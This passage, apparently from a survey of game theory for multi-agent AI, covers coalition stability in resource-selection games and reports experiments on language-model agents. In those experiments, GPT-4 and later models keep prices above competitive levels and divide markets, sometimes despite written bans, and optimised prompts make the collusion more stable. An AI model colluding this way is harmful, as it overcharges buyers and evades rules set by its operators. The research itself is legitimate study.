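A mixture of lone agents and larger groups can make a stable policy impossible, as the earlier example of three agents taking turns against a fourth shows. Feldman and Tennenholtz found the exact limits on group size for identical resources with strictly rising costs when most agents act alone. If the total number of agents is odd, a stable policy always exists as long as no group has more than three members. If the total is even, the limit is two members. With larger groups, no stable policy exists for some cost functions.

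An example with two pools shows why an odd number of agents helps. Suppose nine agents split four and five, and three of them form a group. The operator puts one member in the pool of four and the other two in the pool of five. The first member can't get its load below four, because even if both partners left the pool of five and it moved in, it would join three others there. With ten agents split five and five, the same manoeuvre would cut its load from five to four, and the group's members can take turns getting the lower load.

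### Groups that overlap

An agent may belong to a team, a department and a company at once. Caskurlu and colleagues asked which patterns of overlapping groups guarantee a stable outcome in a single round. Their results assume that a resource's cost strictly rises with its load, and that a group deviates if at least one member gains and none loses.

| Groups that may deviate | Any resources | Two resources | Identical resources |
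|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, such as rival companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nested groups, such as teams within departments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs of neighbours in a line, such as a queue | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone within some distance of a central member | No | No | No |

The line result for identical resources follows from the counting proof above. If the operator assigns agents to the resources in rotation, following the order of the line, any run of neighbours is spread evenly across the resources.

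Showing the failure for nested groups takes a very large example, with 14,052 agents and 2,001 resources. Agents may deviate alone, in any of six separate groups of 2,342, or all together. If all the agents together cannot improve on an allocation, almost all the resources with room for one more user must be of two particular types. One of the six groups would then need at least two members on each of 994 such resources and another 1,159 members elsewhere, for a total of 3,147, but it has only 2,342. Adding the group of all agents to a division that was stable without it can therefore destroy stability. The example shows that stability is not guaranteed, but it does not show that failures are common, because its costs are carefully chosen.

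This problem does not arise when the resources are identical. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, prove that there is then an outcome that withstands deviations by any single agent, by any group in one known division of the agents, and by all the agents together, even if some agents can use only some of the resources. An operator with identical servers can therefore resist known groups without wasting capacity.

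Communication links produce a different pattern, because an agent may be linked to several others who are not linked to each other. Çaşkurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On efficient computation of equilibrium under social coalition structures*, consider two identical pools, an odd number of agents and a list of pairs that may deviate. A stable outcome exists exactly when the operator can pick fewer than half of the agents so that every listed pair includes at least one of them. The operator puts these agents in the less crowded pool, so no listed pair is entirely in the more crowded one, and only such a pair could gain by having one member leave.

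With five agents whose links form a line, the operator can pick the second and the fourth. If the two ends are also linked, the line becomes a ring and no two agents are enough. Any three agents in the ring include two neighbours, so whichever agents the operator puts in the busier pool, some pair there can deviate. A network in which one coordinator talks to everyone else is safe because the coordinator belongs to every linked pair, but a chat room open to all is unsafe. Deciding whether a large network is safe is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

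Hoefer, Penn and colleagues (2010), in *Considerate Equilibrium*, reach a more hopeful result about networks by assuming goodwill between linked agents. In their model, a group may deviate only if all its members are linked to one another, and it won't deviate if that would hurt any agent linked to a member. If cost strictly rises with load, every network then has a stable outcome, and a fast method finds one that is also a Nash equilibrium. In the ring of five, suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 share the busier pool. Agents 1 and 2 could gain if one of them left, but they stay because leaving would hurt their neighbours, agents 3 and 5.

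A link between agents can thus make a joint policy safer or less safe, depending on how it affects their behavior. If it only lets two agents plan together, it adds a pair that the operator must guard against. If agents also avoid harming those they are linked to, it may prevent a deviation. The mathematics gives no reason to expect such restraint from software agents unless someone built it in. Even then, the operator should compute the allocation centrally, because Hoefer and colleagues construct a game in which considerate groups cycle forever as they keep improving their positions.

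### How much a coalition can gain or damage

An outcome that isn't fully stable may still leave coalitions little to gain. *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2014) studies jobs of unequal size on identical machines. In a variant of the earlier six-job example, one machine runs two jobs of size 5, and two others each run a job of size 3 and one of size 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the two large jobs can again trade places with the two smallest, which cuts the large jobs' costs from 10 to 8 and the small jobs' costs from 5 to 4.

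Each member of this coalition saves 20%. Feldman and Tamir prove that no coalition can do better than this from a Nash equilibrium on three machines, in the sense that at least one member always saves 20% or less. With $m$ machines, no coalition can cut every member's cost by more than a factor of

$$2 - \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

With ten machines, this still allows every member to save as much as 45%, so the guarantee is weak for a large cluster. The operator can strengthen it by assigning jobs from largest to smallest, each to the least loaded machine. At least one member of any coalition then saves no more than about 10% on three machines, and less than 25% on any number of machines.

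These bounds matter if coordination is costly for agents. *Cooperate or Compete* (2024), a model of coalition formation in congestion games, notes that the cost of making joint decisions reduces the benefit of cooperating. If taking part costs an agent more than it would save, it will refuse, and a deviation that needs its consent will fail. Payments weaken this protection, because the members who gain most can compensate the one who gains least. When a coalition deviates from a Nash equilibrium on three or more machines, one member's cost may fall by an arbitrarily large factor.

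Feldman and Tamir also prove limits on how much a coalition can harm outsiders, and this harm is what economists and lawyers mean by collusion. In the example, the costs of the two outsiders, the jobs of size 3, rise from 5 to 8. A coalition that leaves a Nash equilibrium can never double an outsider's cost. If the operator used the largest-first rule, the increase is below 50%.

Another approach, from *Stability Scores* (Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2018), is to count how many coalitions of each size have a profitable deviation, and to treat an outcome as more stable if fewer small coalitions do. In one example, six agents use four identical resources for two rounds and choose all their actions in advance. An agent's cost in each round is the number of agents using its resource. In each round, two of the resources have two agents each and the other two have one each.

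| Pairs that share in round 1 | Pairs that share in round 2 | Smallest group that can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | Two agents |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | Four agents |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 5, 2 and 6 | None |

In the first row, agent 1 can move out in round 1 and agent 2 in round 2. Each then shares a resource once instead of twice, and its total cost falls from 4 to 3. Changing who shares with whom prevents this without raising any agent's total cost.

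The remedy stops working over many rounds. Six agents form only 15 pairs, and two pairs share a resource in each round, so by the eighth round some pair must have shared twice and can gain by taking turns. Feldman and colleagues estimate how many pairs can gain if the operator picks a Nash equilibrium at random and each extra user adds at least as much cost as the one before. By their formula, about 95% of pairs could gain over 40 rounds in a game of this size.

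### A size limit can protect bad outcomes

Limiting coalition size lets more outcomes count as stable, including some very inefficient ones. Andelman and colleagues measure the inefficiency by comparing the highest load on any machine in the worst stable outcome with the lowest maximum load that any allocation could achieve. Suppose ten jobs run on ten machines, and each job has a different machine on which it finishes almost at once, but takes an hour on any other. If each job is on the machine that suits the next job, and the last job is on the machine that suits the first, the jobs can gain as a group only if all ten move together.

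The worst outcome that withstands groups smaller than the number of machines can therefore be arbitrarily bad. If groups of any size can form, the worst outcome that withstands them is at most $2m - 1$ times as bad as the best outcome for $m$ machines, or 19 times for ten. For size limits between these two cases, allowing larger groups improves the worst case, but the ratio may still grow with the number of jobs. With two machines and 100 jobs, an outcome that withstands groups of up to five can be ten times worse than the best, while one that withstands all groups is at most twice as bad.

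These figures apply when different machines suit different jobs. On identical machines, even the worst Nash equilibrium is at most twice as bad as the best allocation, and requiring stability against coalitions barely improves that bound. But an operator with varied hardware may want large groups to be able to coordinate, because those groups would move away from the worst allocations.

### Which AI agents can work together

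Caskurlu and colleagues give three reasons why some groups may be unable to form: their members may find it hard to act together, may have no private way to communicate, or may be separated by an institution. Each reason suggests a way to divide AI agents, but all three barriers are weaker for software than for people.

The clearest way to divide agents into groups is by owner. A computing platform can group agents by customer account and spread each customer's jobs across its servers. But a customer presumably cares about the total delay across its jobs and will accept a longer delay for one if another gains more, so the results on payments inside groups apply. Two agents per customer are safe when each job is a single choice, but with three or more, the platform also needs to know how quickly its servers slow down under load. Grouping by account also misses deals between customers.

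Agents can also be tied by a shared underlying model. Two agents that run on the same model may be able to coordinate without messages, because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. Agents that share a model can have different owners. Suppose two customers each run two agents, one on each of two models. Every agent then has one partner through its owner and another through its model, and the four ties form a ring. These groups overlap without one containing the other, and the agents cannot be arranged in a line that keeps the members of every group next to each other, so none of the general guarantees for different resources covers them.

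An operator can control communication links more easily than other ties between agents. The results for two identical pools suggest routing all messages through one coordinator in the quieter pool. This works only if the operator knows about every link. In the line of five agents, a single hidden channel between the two ends removes the stable outcome. Agents on a shared cluster might create such a channel through a common file or the timing of their jobs.

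A limit on size alone is harder to justify. The usual reason for ignoring large coalitions is that larger groups of people find it harder to agree on a plan and carry it out. But a program that controls 100 agents can send the same instruction to all of them almost as easily as to two. If the agents have separate owners with conflicting aims, bargaining may still limit the size of groups, but the number of agents is a poor guide to how many parties have to agree.

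### Copies of agents

A customer who can start more copies of an agent can also change the total number of agents, on which the guarantee depends. Suppose nine agents repeatedly use a set of identical pools, with three belonging to one customer and the other six acting alone. A stable policy exists because the total is odd and no group has more than three members. If the customer starts one more copy, its group has four members, but the group size limit for ten agents is two. Adding an unaffiliated agent instead would also remove the guarantee, because the total would become even while the customer's group still had three members.

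The operator could compute a new policy each time an agent arrives, but for some cost functions no stable policy would exist. A customer who knows this could add a copy just to make a stable policy impossible. The one-round theorem of Anshelevich and colleagues is more robust because it holds for any group size and any total number of agents. It still requires the operator to know which group each new copy belongs to, and it doesn't cover payments or turn-taking.

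Copies can also undermine the assumption that each party makes a single choice. A customer with two agents can use both pools at once instead of picking one. This recreates the earlier two-pool example, in which each customer sends a second copy to the other's pool and both end up worse off. Each of the four agents still makes a single choice, but the two customers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium.

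A cap on what each agent may use, like the one in the shared-cluster experiment by Huang and colleagues, does not prevent this, because an owner could double its allowance by starting a second agent. A limit on each customer works better. If a customer may run only one job at a time, extra copies of its agent give it no extra places, and the results for single choices apply again. The platform then has to prevent a customer from opening several accounts that appear unrelated.

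## Markets: when the stable outcome is the collusive one

In the examples so far, a stable allocation was good for the operator. In a market, sellers' payoffs do not include buyers' losses, so an outcome that no group of sellers wants to leave may be the one that costs buyers the most. Competition can also be stable, but mainly when sellers meet only once and cannot trust one another. AI pricing agents meet repeatedly, and in experiments they often keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

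### Two sellers and two towns

Suppose two sellers each choose one of two towns. A seller earns 10 if it has a town to itself and 4 if both choose the same town. This is a resource selection game because each seller picks one resource, a town, and earns less if the other picks it too. If they split the towns, each earns 10, the highest payoff in the game, so the split is a strong equilibrium. Coalitions cannot gain by deviating even if they use coin tosses, side payments or turn-taking, because no coalition can average more than 10 per member.

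Buyers in each town now face a monopoly and are as badly off as if the sellers had agreed to divide the towns between them. The sellers need not have agreed to anything, because once one of them is in the first town, the other prefers the second. A game theorist would see no collusion because nobody has deviated, and a lawyer might find no agreement to prosecute.

A competition authority would want both sellers to serve both towns. Suppose they can, and each earns 4 in any town they share. If both stay in their own towns, each still earns 10. A seller that expands into the other's town earns 14 and leaves its rival with 4. If both expand, each earns 8. Expanding always adds 4, so both do it, as in the earlier two-pool example. Limiting each agent to one pool made both better off in that example, and the same limit applied to these sellers guarantees a monopoly in each town.

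### Choosing how much to sell

In many markets, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total sold by all firms. Economists call this Cournot competition. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Cartel | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
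| One firm cheats on the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

If one firm sells 4 units, the other earns the most by also selling 4, so selling 4 each is a Nash equilibrium. The firms' combined profit is highest when they sell 6 units in total, so a cartel would have each sell 3. But a firm that expects its partner to sell 3 earns the most by selling 4.5.

The game's only Nash equilibrium is not strong, because both firms would gain by moving to the cartel together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, because no other agreement between the firms, including the cartel, would hold. The difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay is 32 at the Nash equilibrium and 18 under the cartel, so the cartel costs buyers 14 and brings the two firms only 4.

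This market is not a resource selection game, because a firm's effect on its rival depends on how much it sells, not just on whether it is present. It would be a resource selection game if 20 small sellers each had one unit and chose only whether to bring it to market. Sellers would then enter until the price fell to 1 or 0, and that outcome would be a strong equilibrium. A firm with many units behaves differently because each extra unit it sells lowers the price of all its others. It resembles the customer in the previous section who runs several agents and cares about their combined result.

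With more than two firms, a smaller group might form a cartel. If three firms face the same demand, each sells 3 units at the Nash equilibrium and earns 9. Two of them could cut their output to 2.25 each, which would raise the price from 3 to 4.5 and their profits to about 10.1 each. The third firm's profit would rise even more, from 9 to 13.5, while buyers would lose. However, either cartel member could then earn about 11.4 by selling more than it promised. With the third firm's output fixed, the pair's only Nash equilibrium is to sell 3 each, so their deal is not self-enforcing.

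Bernheim and Whinston (1987) applied coalition-proofness to Cournot competition in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*. The conclusion from the example holds for a much wider class of games, in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and on one number that summarises the others' actions, such as their total output. Every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of such a game is coalition-proof if no player wants to do more when the others do more, and if a rise in the others' total always hurts a player or always helps it. Here, a deviation counts only if every member of the deviating coalition strictly gains.

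Firms that meet once and can only talk therefore cannot sustain a cartel in such markets. This protection depends on the firms distrusting each other. The readable code and enforceable contracts described earlier would remove that distrust, and repeated interaction can too.

### When sellers meet again and again

Price competition is the simplest example of how a cartel can enforce itself. Suppose $n$ sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest seller, dividing equally if prices are tied. This is not a resource selection game either, since a seller's sales depend on how its price compares with the others. If the sellers compete only once, any price above cost gives some seller a reason to undercut it, so they end up charging cost and making no profit.

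Now suppose they meet in every period with no known end. Let $M$ be the profit that a monopolist would earn per period, and let $\delta$ again be the weight that each seller gives to the next period relative to this one. All sellers charge the monopoly price, and each earns $M/n$. If anyone undercuts, they all charge cost from then on. A seller that shaves its price slightly takes almost the whole of $M$ once and gets nothing afterwards. It has no reason to do so if

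$$\frac{M}{n}\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{M}{n(1-\delta)} \ge M, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac1n.$$

Two sellers need a $\delta$ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. A group of sellers that undercut together would share $M$, so a lone seller is the hardest to deter. In the Cournot example, a firm that cheats gains 2.25 at once and then loses 2 in every later period, so the cartel holds if $\delta$ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

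Software makes this condition easy to meet because it lets rivals respond quickly to a price cut. If sellers discount profits by 10% a year and can respond within a day, $\delta$ is about 0.9997, which meets the condition even with more than 3,000 sellers. Real cartels break down at far smaller sizes because of problems the formula leaves out, such as the difficulty of detecting cheating or agreeing on a price. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* (Ghaemi) reviews experiments with language-model sellers in which coordination was very stable with two sellers, broke down occasionally with three or four, and was hard to sustain with five or more.

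Repetition also reverses what coalition-proofness implies for buyers. In the one-shot game, buyers were protected because a cartel would collapse. In the repeated game, two patient sellers competing in every period would still be a Nash equilibrium, but not a coalition-proof one, because both would prefer the cartel and neither would break the agreement.

A permanent price war is a weak threat because all the sellers would rather end it. Sellers who are patient enough can instead use the scapegoat method described earlier. If the sellers know which period is the last, the cartel should break down in that period, and therefore in every earlier one, as the turn-taking deal did.

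### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on collusion between AI agents in markets. Pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 periods for two competing firms with similar but not identical products. In each period, each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote itself notes for the next period. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they didn't know that their rival was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

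Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. In this market a product costs 1 to make, the one-shot Nash price is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. The first prompt led to even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and brought total profits close to those of a monopolist.

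In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72. Using a more capable model therefore did not make the agents compete prices down.

Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the runs to various early periods, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set a price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These effects are small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92, and the researchers also erased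 the agent's other notes each time, so the new sentence may not account for the whole change. Still, the experiment shows that the plans influenced the prices.

The agents also responded to each other's price changes. If one cut its price by 10 cents, a rival with the first prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and a rival with the second prompt by about a fifth of a cent. The response then faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. However, the response is much milder than the price war in the formula above and may not make undercutting unprofitable. When they paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, the second agent charged less and earned more.

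### Language models that choose quantities

Yao and colleagues, whose network agents cooperated instead of settling at an equilibrium, also had Gemini models play a Cournot game. Each agent's payoff equaled the profit of a firm with no costs when the price is 15 minus total output. At the Nash equilibrium each firm sells 5 units and earns 25, while in a cartel each sells 3.75 and earns about 28.

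In one run, both agents began with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4, even though this reduced its profit to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. The rival followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. The researchers then made the rival produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and the other agent went back up to 5. When they made the rival cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

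Cooperation faded as the end approached. An agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round an agent played its best response. By backward induction, agents who know when the game ends should never cooperate, so buyers who relied on this theory would have underestimated the risk of collusion.

Yao and colleagues call the low-output result the social optimum because they add up only the agents' payoffs. If the agents are firms selling to the public, the same result is a cartel. In their network game, whether low bids are better also depends on whose payoffs are counted. Two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, pay what they bid, and receive capacity in proportion to their bids. The whole network is worth 2 to either agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and profits 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the network and profits 0.9, but the network's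 owner collects 0.2 instead of 1.

Much of the collusion in the network game came from the instructions. Under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", they explained that everyone gains if all agents lower their bids by the same factor. They also advised the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish anyone who exploited it. Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents given a Cournot prompt that asked only for the highest total profit over all rounds changed their output slowly, and their behavior depended on their initial choices.

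Groups of more than two agents learned to cooperate when each could see what every other agent did. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not cooperate, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its own payoff. Cooperation also broke down suddenly when one agent valued the resource much more than the other.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied a market close to the two-town example. Two firms could each sell two products, and the researchers measured how far each firm specialised in one of them compared with the Nash equilibrium. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones. There were 90 runs under each of three sets of rules:

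| Rules | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50% |
| A written ban in each agent's prompt | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Under the third set of rules, a program checked the agents' outputs for signs of market division. A first offence brought a warning, and later ones brought fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profits. Such penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if the chance of detection times the expected loss is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents did not simply read the rules and comply.

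However, market division is not a reliable sign of harm to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and a product's price was 100 minus half its total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm sells about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, at a price of about 63. The agents in that experiment often settled near 80 units of the lower-cost product and 5 of the other. The market then looks divided, but these quantities imply a price of 57.50, which is better for buyers than the Nash equilibrium and slightly worse for the firms. In a true cartel, each firm would sell only its lower-cost product, 60 units of it, at a price of 70. The fall from 50% to 5.6% therefore shows that fines changed who sold what, but does not by itself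 show that buyers paid less.

### Learning rules that settle on a cartel

A repeated market has many equilibria, some competitive and some not, and the theory of coalitions assumes that sellers move between them by agreement. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that learning can also move sellers between equilibria, without any agreement. In the model, each firm has a belief about how its rivals behave and plays close to its best response. From time to time, it tests the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally experiments with another, and it experiments less often when its expected profit is higher.

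A firm that is doing badly is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. In the long run, the firms spend almost all their time in arrangements where the worst-off firm does as well as possible. In a repeated Cournot market, every firm then earns more than the least profitable firm does at the one-shot Nash equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. The firms don't keep competing in every round, even though doing so is still an equilibrium.

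In the proof, the firms in a cartel restrict their output until one of them visibly departs from the plan, then compete for a fixed number of rounds before restricting output again. In the earlier Cournot example, a firm gains 2.25 by cheating and loses 2 in each round of competition, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating if $\delta$ is at least about 0.67. The firms need to remember only the last two rounds.

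Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions, which are demanding. The firms must be patient, remember enough of the past and observe one another accurately, and someone must choose suitable settings for the learning rule. The firms must also update their beliefs on a common schedule and restart the market to gather data. The result applies to this learning rule, in which success makes a firm less willing to experiment, and other rules may produce different outcomes.

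### Collusion, or prompts and learning rules?

Whether any of this is collusion depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly: it occurs when learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. On a narrower view, high prices are collusive only if the agents sustain them by punishing anyone who undercuts. Without such punishment, prices might be high only because a prompt discouraged price cuts, or because an algorithm explored too little to learn that cuts would be profitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research suggesting that poor exploration explains some apparent collusion among simpler learning algorithms.

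The clearest evidence that prompts matter comes from an auction experiment by Fish and colleagues. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. When a sentence in the prompt said that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When the sentence instead said that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and made 0.6%.

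In the pricing game, however, prices stayed above the competitive level with every prompt that Fish and colleagues tried. In one version, they told the agents that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones. This should weaken a cartel that depends on patience, but the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction, and the agents' plans even mentioned price wars more often. This is some evidence that the agents were not weighing future punishments as the theory assumes. It is not conclusive, because the prompt did not specify how much to discount the future, and two sellers can sustain a cartel even if they are quite impatient.

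Other experiments fit the theory better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient language-model agents held prices 22% above the competitive level, while a patient agent paired with an impatient one held them only 10% above it. Using models of different sizes did not help buyers. Telling the agents to avoid collusion did lower prices, unlike the written ban in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The two experiments used different markets and models, so it is hard to say when such an instruction will work. A firm may also have no incentive to give the instruction, and a regulator may be unable to check that the firm has given it.

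Firms have an incentive to find profitable prompts, which is the main reason not to dismiss these results as a product of wording. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process rewrote the agents' prompts over three rounds to raise their profits. Agents with the original prompts had colluded only loosely, with unstable prices. With new instructions to keep steady discounts relative to one another and avoid ties, the agents' prices became more stable and their profits more equal. The strategies also worked in market settings that the process had not used. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could end up with similar instructions without intending to collude.

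The two explanations are therefore compatible. A prompt or a learning rule can lead agents to high prices, and repeated play can then give them a reason to keep prices high. Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a prompt's wording causes the high prices, the firm can change it. But if high prices are an equilibrium, the effect of a better prompt may not last, and a regulator would have to change the market, for example by fining market division or limiting what sellers can see of one another.

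Asking the model whether it will collude is no substitute for either remedy. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using its help to set prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and its answer was no. Several merchants could each accept that answer in good faith, let the model set their prices, and end up overcharging their customers together.

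## What AI agents do when they share resources

The existence theorems describe where agents could settle if each pursued its own payoff and moved whenever doing so would increase it. Language-model agents often do neither. In several experiments, groups of them stayed crowded on one resource although any member could have done better by leaving on its own, so the outcome was not even a Nash equilibrium. Agents built on the same model tend to respond alike, which can look like collusion but hurts the agents themselves. Agents also form deliberate alliances over resources, but they agree to them far more reliably than they benefit from them.

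### Two routes and a bridge

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. They copied the design of a 2009 laboratory experiment with human subjects. The simpler version is a resource selection game with two routes, where each agent's cost is 210 plus 10 for every agent on its route. At a Nash equilibrium, nine agents take each route at a cost of 300 each, and no group can do better by switching routes together.

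The researchers varied only how they presented the history of play. Some agents received a full transcript of earlier rounds, including their own reasoning, and others received a short summary. With full transcripts, the less crowded route typically held only about 15% of the agents, because the crowd kept moving from one route to the other. With summaries, it held about 40%, much closer to an even split. The averages don't show this difference, because in nearly every version each route had about nine users on average, which looks like equilibrium.

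The other version adds a bridge that joins the first half of one route to the second half of the other. Taking the bridge always costs less than either original route, whatever the other agents do, so all 18 agents take it at the only Nash equilibrium. Each then pays 360, compared with 300 without the bridge. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey worse. The equilibrium is not strong, because eight agents could split evenly between the original routes and cut their cost from 360 to 350. No smaller group can gain. The eight agents' deal is not self-enforcing, because any one of them could then cut its cost to 290 by returning to the bridge.

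The human subjects came fairly close to this equilibrium: on average, 14.8 of the 18 used the bridge. The number of GPT-4o agents on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on what they were shown. They came closest to the equilibrium when they saw a summary of their own choices and of their regret, meaning how much more they could have earned with the best choice in each round. They were furthest from it when they saw a full transcript of everyone's choices and their own raw payoffs.

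Goodyear and colleagues show that the same model's behavior can match or contradict the theory, depending on how its record of past play is kept. An operator who wants predictable agents could give them short summaries that include regrets. In a network like this one, though, this would reduce everyone's earnings, because agents who stayed away from the equilibrium generally earned more.

### A warning that fills one road

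Newer models can fail to reach an easier equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini a daily choice between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 1.6 minutes for every agent on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw the day's message and its own last five trips. The researchers tested each message in ten runs of 60 rounds.

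| Daily message to all agents | Share on the busier road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 73% | 71 minutes |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The same name, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 97% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved too. With the warning, the crowd stayed on one road. Most of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, so they apparently avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone else to go there. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents did not learn this from their own slow trips. The researchers extended the ten runs with the warning to 100 rounds,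 and no group got out of this pattern.

Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game, half with the travel times and half with the warning, and averaged about 62 minutes under both. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. In matching groups of GPT agents that received the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds.

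When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' averaged 80. Players could therefore gain by deviating, and the people did. Someone who sends an agent into such a system could be worse off because of how it chooses, while others benefit.

The effect varies with the model and its settings. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering lowered its average with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

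### Good news that fills one server

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) that accurate good news can also lead agents to crowd a resource. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, and in each round an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the shared status report still listed it as unavailable. For the main test, the researchers scripted the opening rounds so that nine agents still had jobs with one round left. All nine then saw a record showing that A had just completed a request. In the final round, A could finish six jobs and B two, with a lottery if too many arrived.

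An agent's chance of success never rises when another agent picks the same server, so this is a resource selection game. If all nine agents send their jobs, the only pure-strategy equilibrium has seven at A and two at B. An agent at A then succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B. This is also a strong equilibrium, and it finishes eight jobs, the most the servers can handle.

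None of the five models found it reliably. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. With all nine agents at A, each had a 6/9 chance of success, and any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by switching to B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overused B, the smaller server, sending it about two-thirds of its requests and finishing 4.9 jobs on average.

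The agents did not know how many competitors remained. When the researchers told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were still active, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's choices did not improve consistently. However, crowding onto A does not always reduce the number of jobs finished. With only six jobs left, or with one more round to play, A alone could finish as many jobs as both servers together.

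### Moving together without a plan

In each final-round test, all nine agents received the same text and could not see one another's choices. Copies of one language model that receive the same text assign the same probability to each possible answer, and each agent's answer is a separate draw from those probabilities. If every agent chose A with probability 0.74, nine independent draws would finish 7.4 jobs on average, the best that identical agents can do without something to tell them apart. Most of the models instead chose A with a probability close to 1.

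Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Across all groups, both versions used the same set of prompts. The table gives the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
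|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

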